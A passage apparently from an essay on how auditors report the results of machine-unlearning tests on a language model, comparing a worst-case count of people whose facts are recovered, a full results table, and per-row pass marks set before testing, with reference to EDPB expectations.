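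Alternatively, the auditor could report the worst case and list the tests: "We recovered at least one fact about 7 of 100 people, using these 1,000 prompts for each." This is closest to the EDPB's wording, because it counts individual people and specifies the attacks it covers. Another auditor can repeat the tests or add to them. The same sentence should include the retain model's result, 2 of 100, since some of the seven may be lucky guesses.

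The weakness of this format is that a company will prefer an auditor who tests very little, because more tests can only make the result worse. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing a minimum set of tests and a number of attempts.

The whole table is the best format when readers have different concerns. The people who asked for deletion need the first three rows, and the company's customers care about the last. For a hazardous capability, a similar table should include the time and computing power needed to restore the knowledge. That figure is crucial if the company publishes the weights, but much less important if it keeps them and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. A table also fits the records the EDPB wants regulators to look for, which include the test results and who tested the model, when, how and to what extent.

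With a table, someone still has to decide whether the model passes, and a company can advertise its best row. The auditor can avoid both problems by setting a pass mark for each row before testing and failing any model that misses one. Nobody has to decide how much privacy to trade for a point of general ability, but somebody still has to choose the pass marks. If the pass mark for relearning were at most five people above the retain model, this model would miss it by 23 people.
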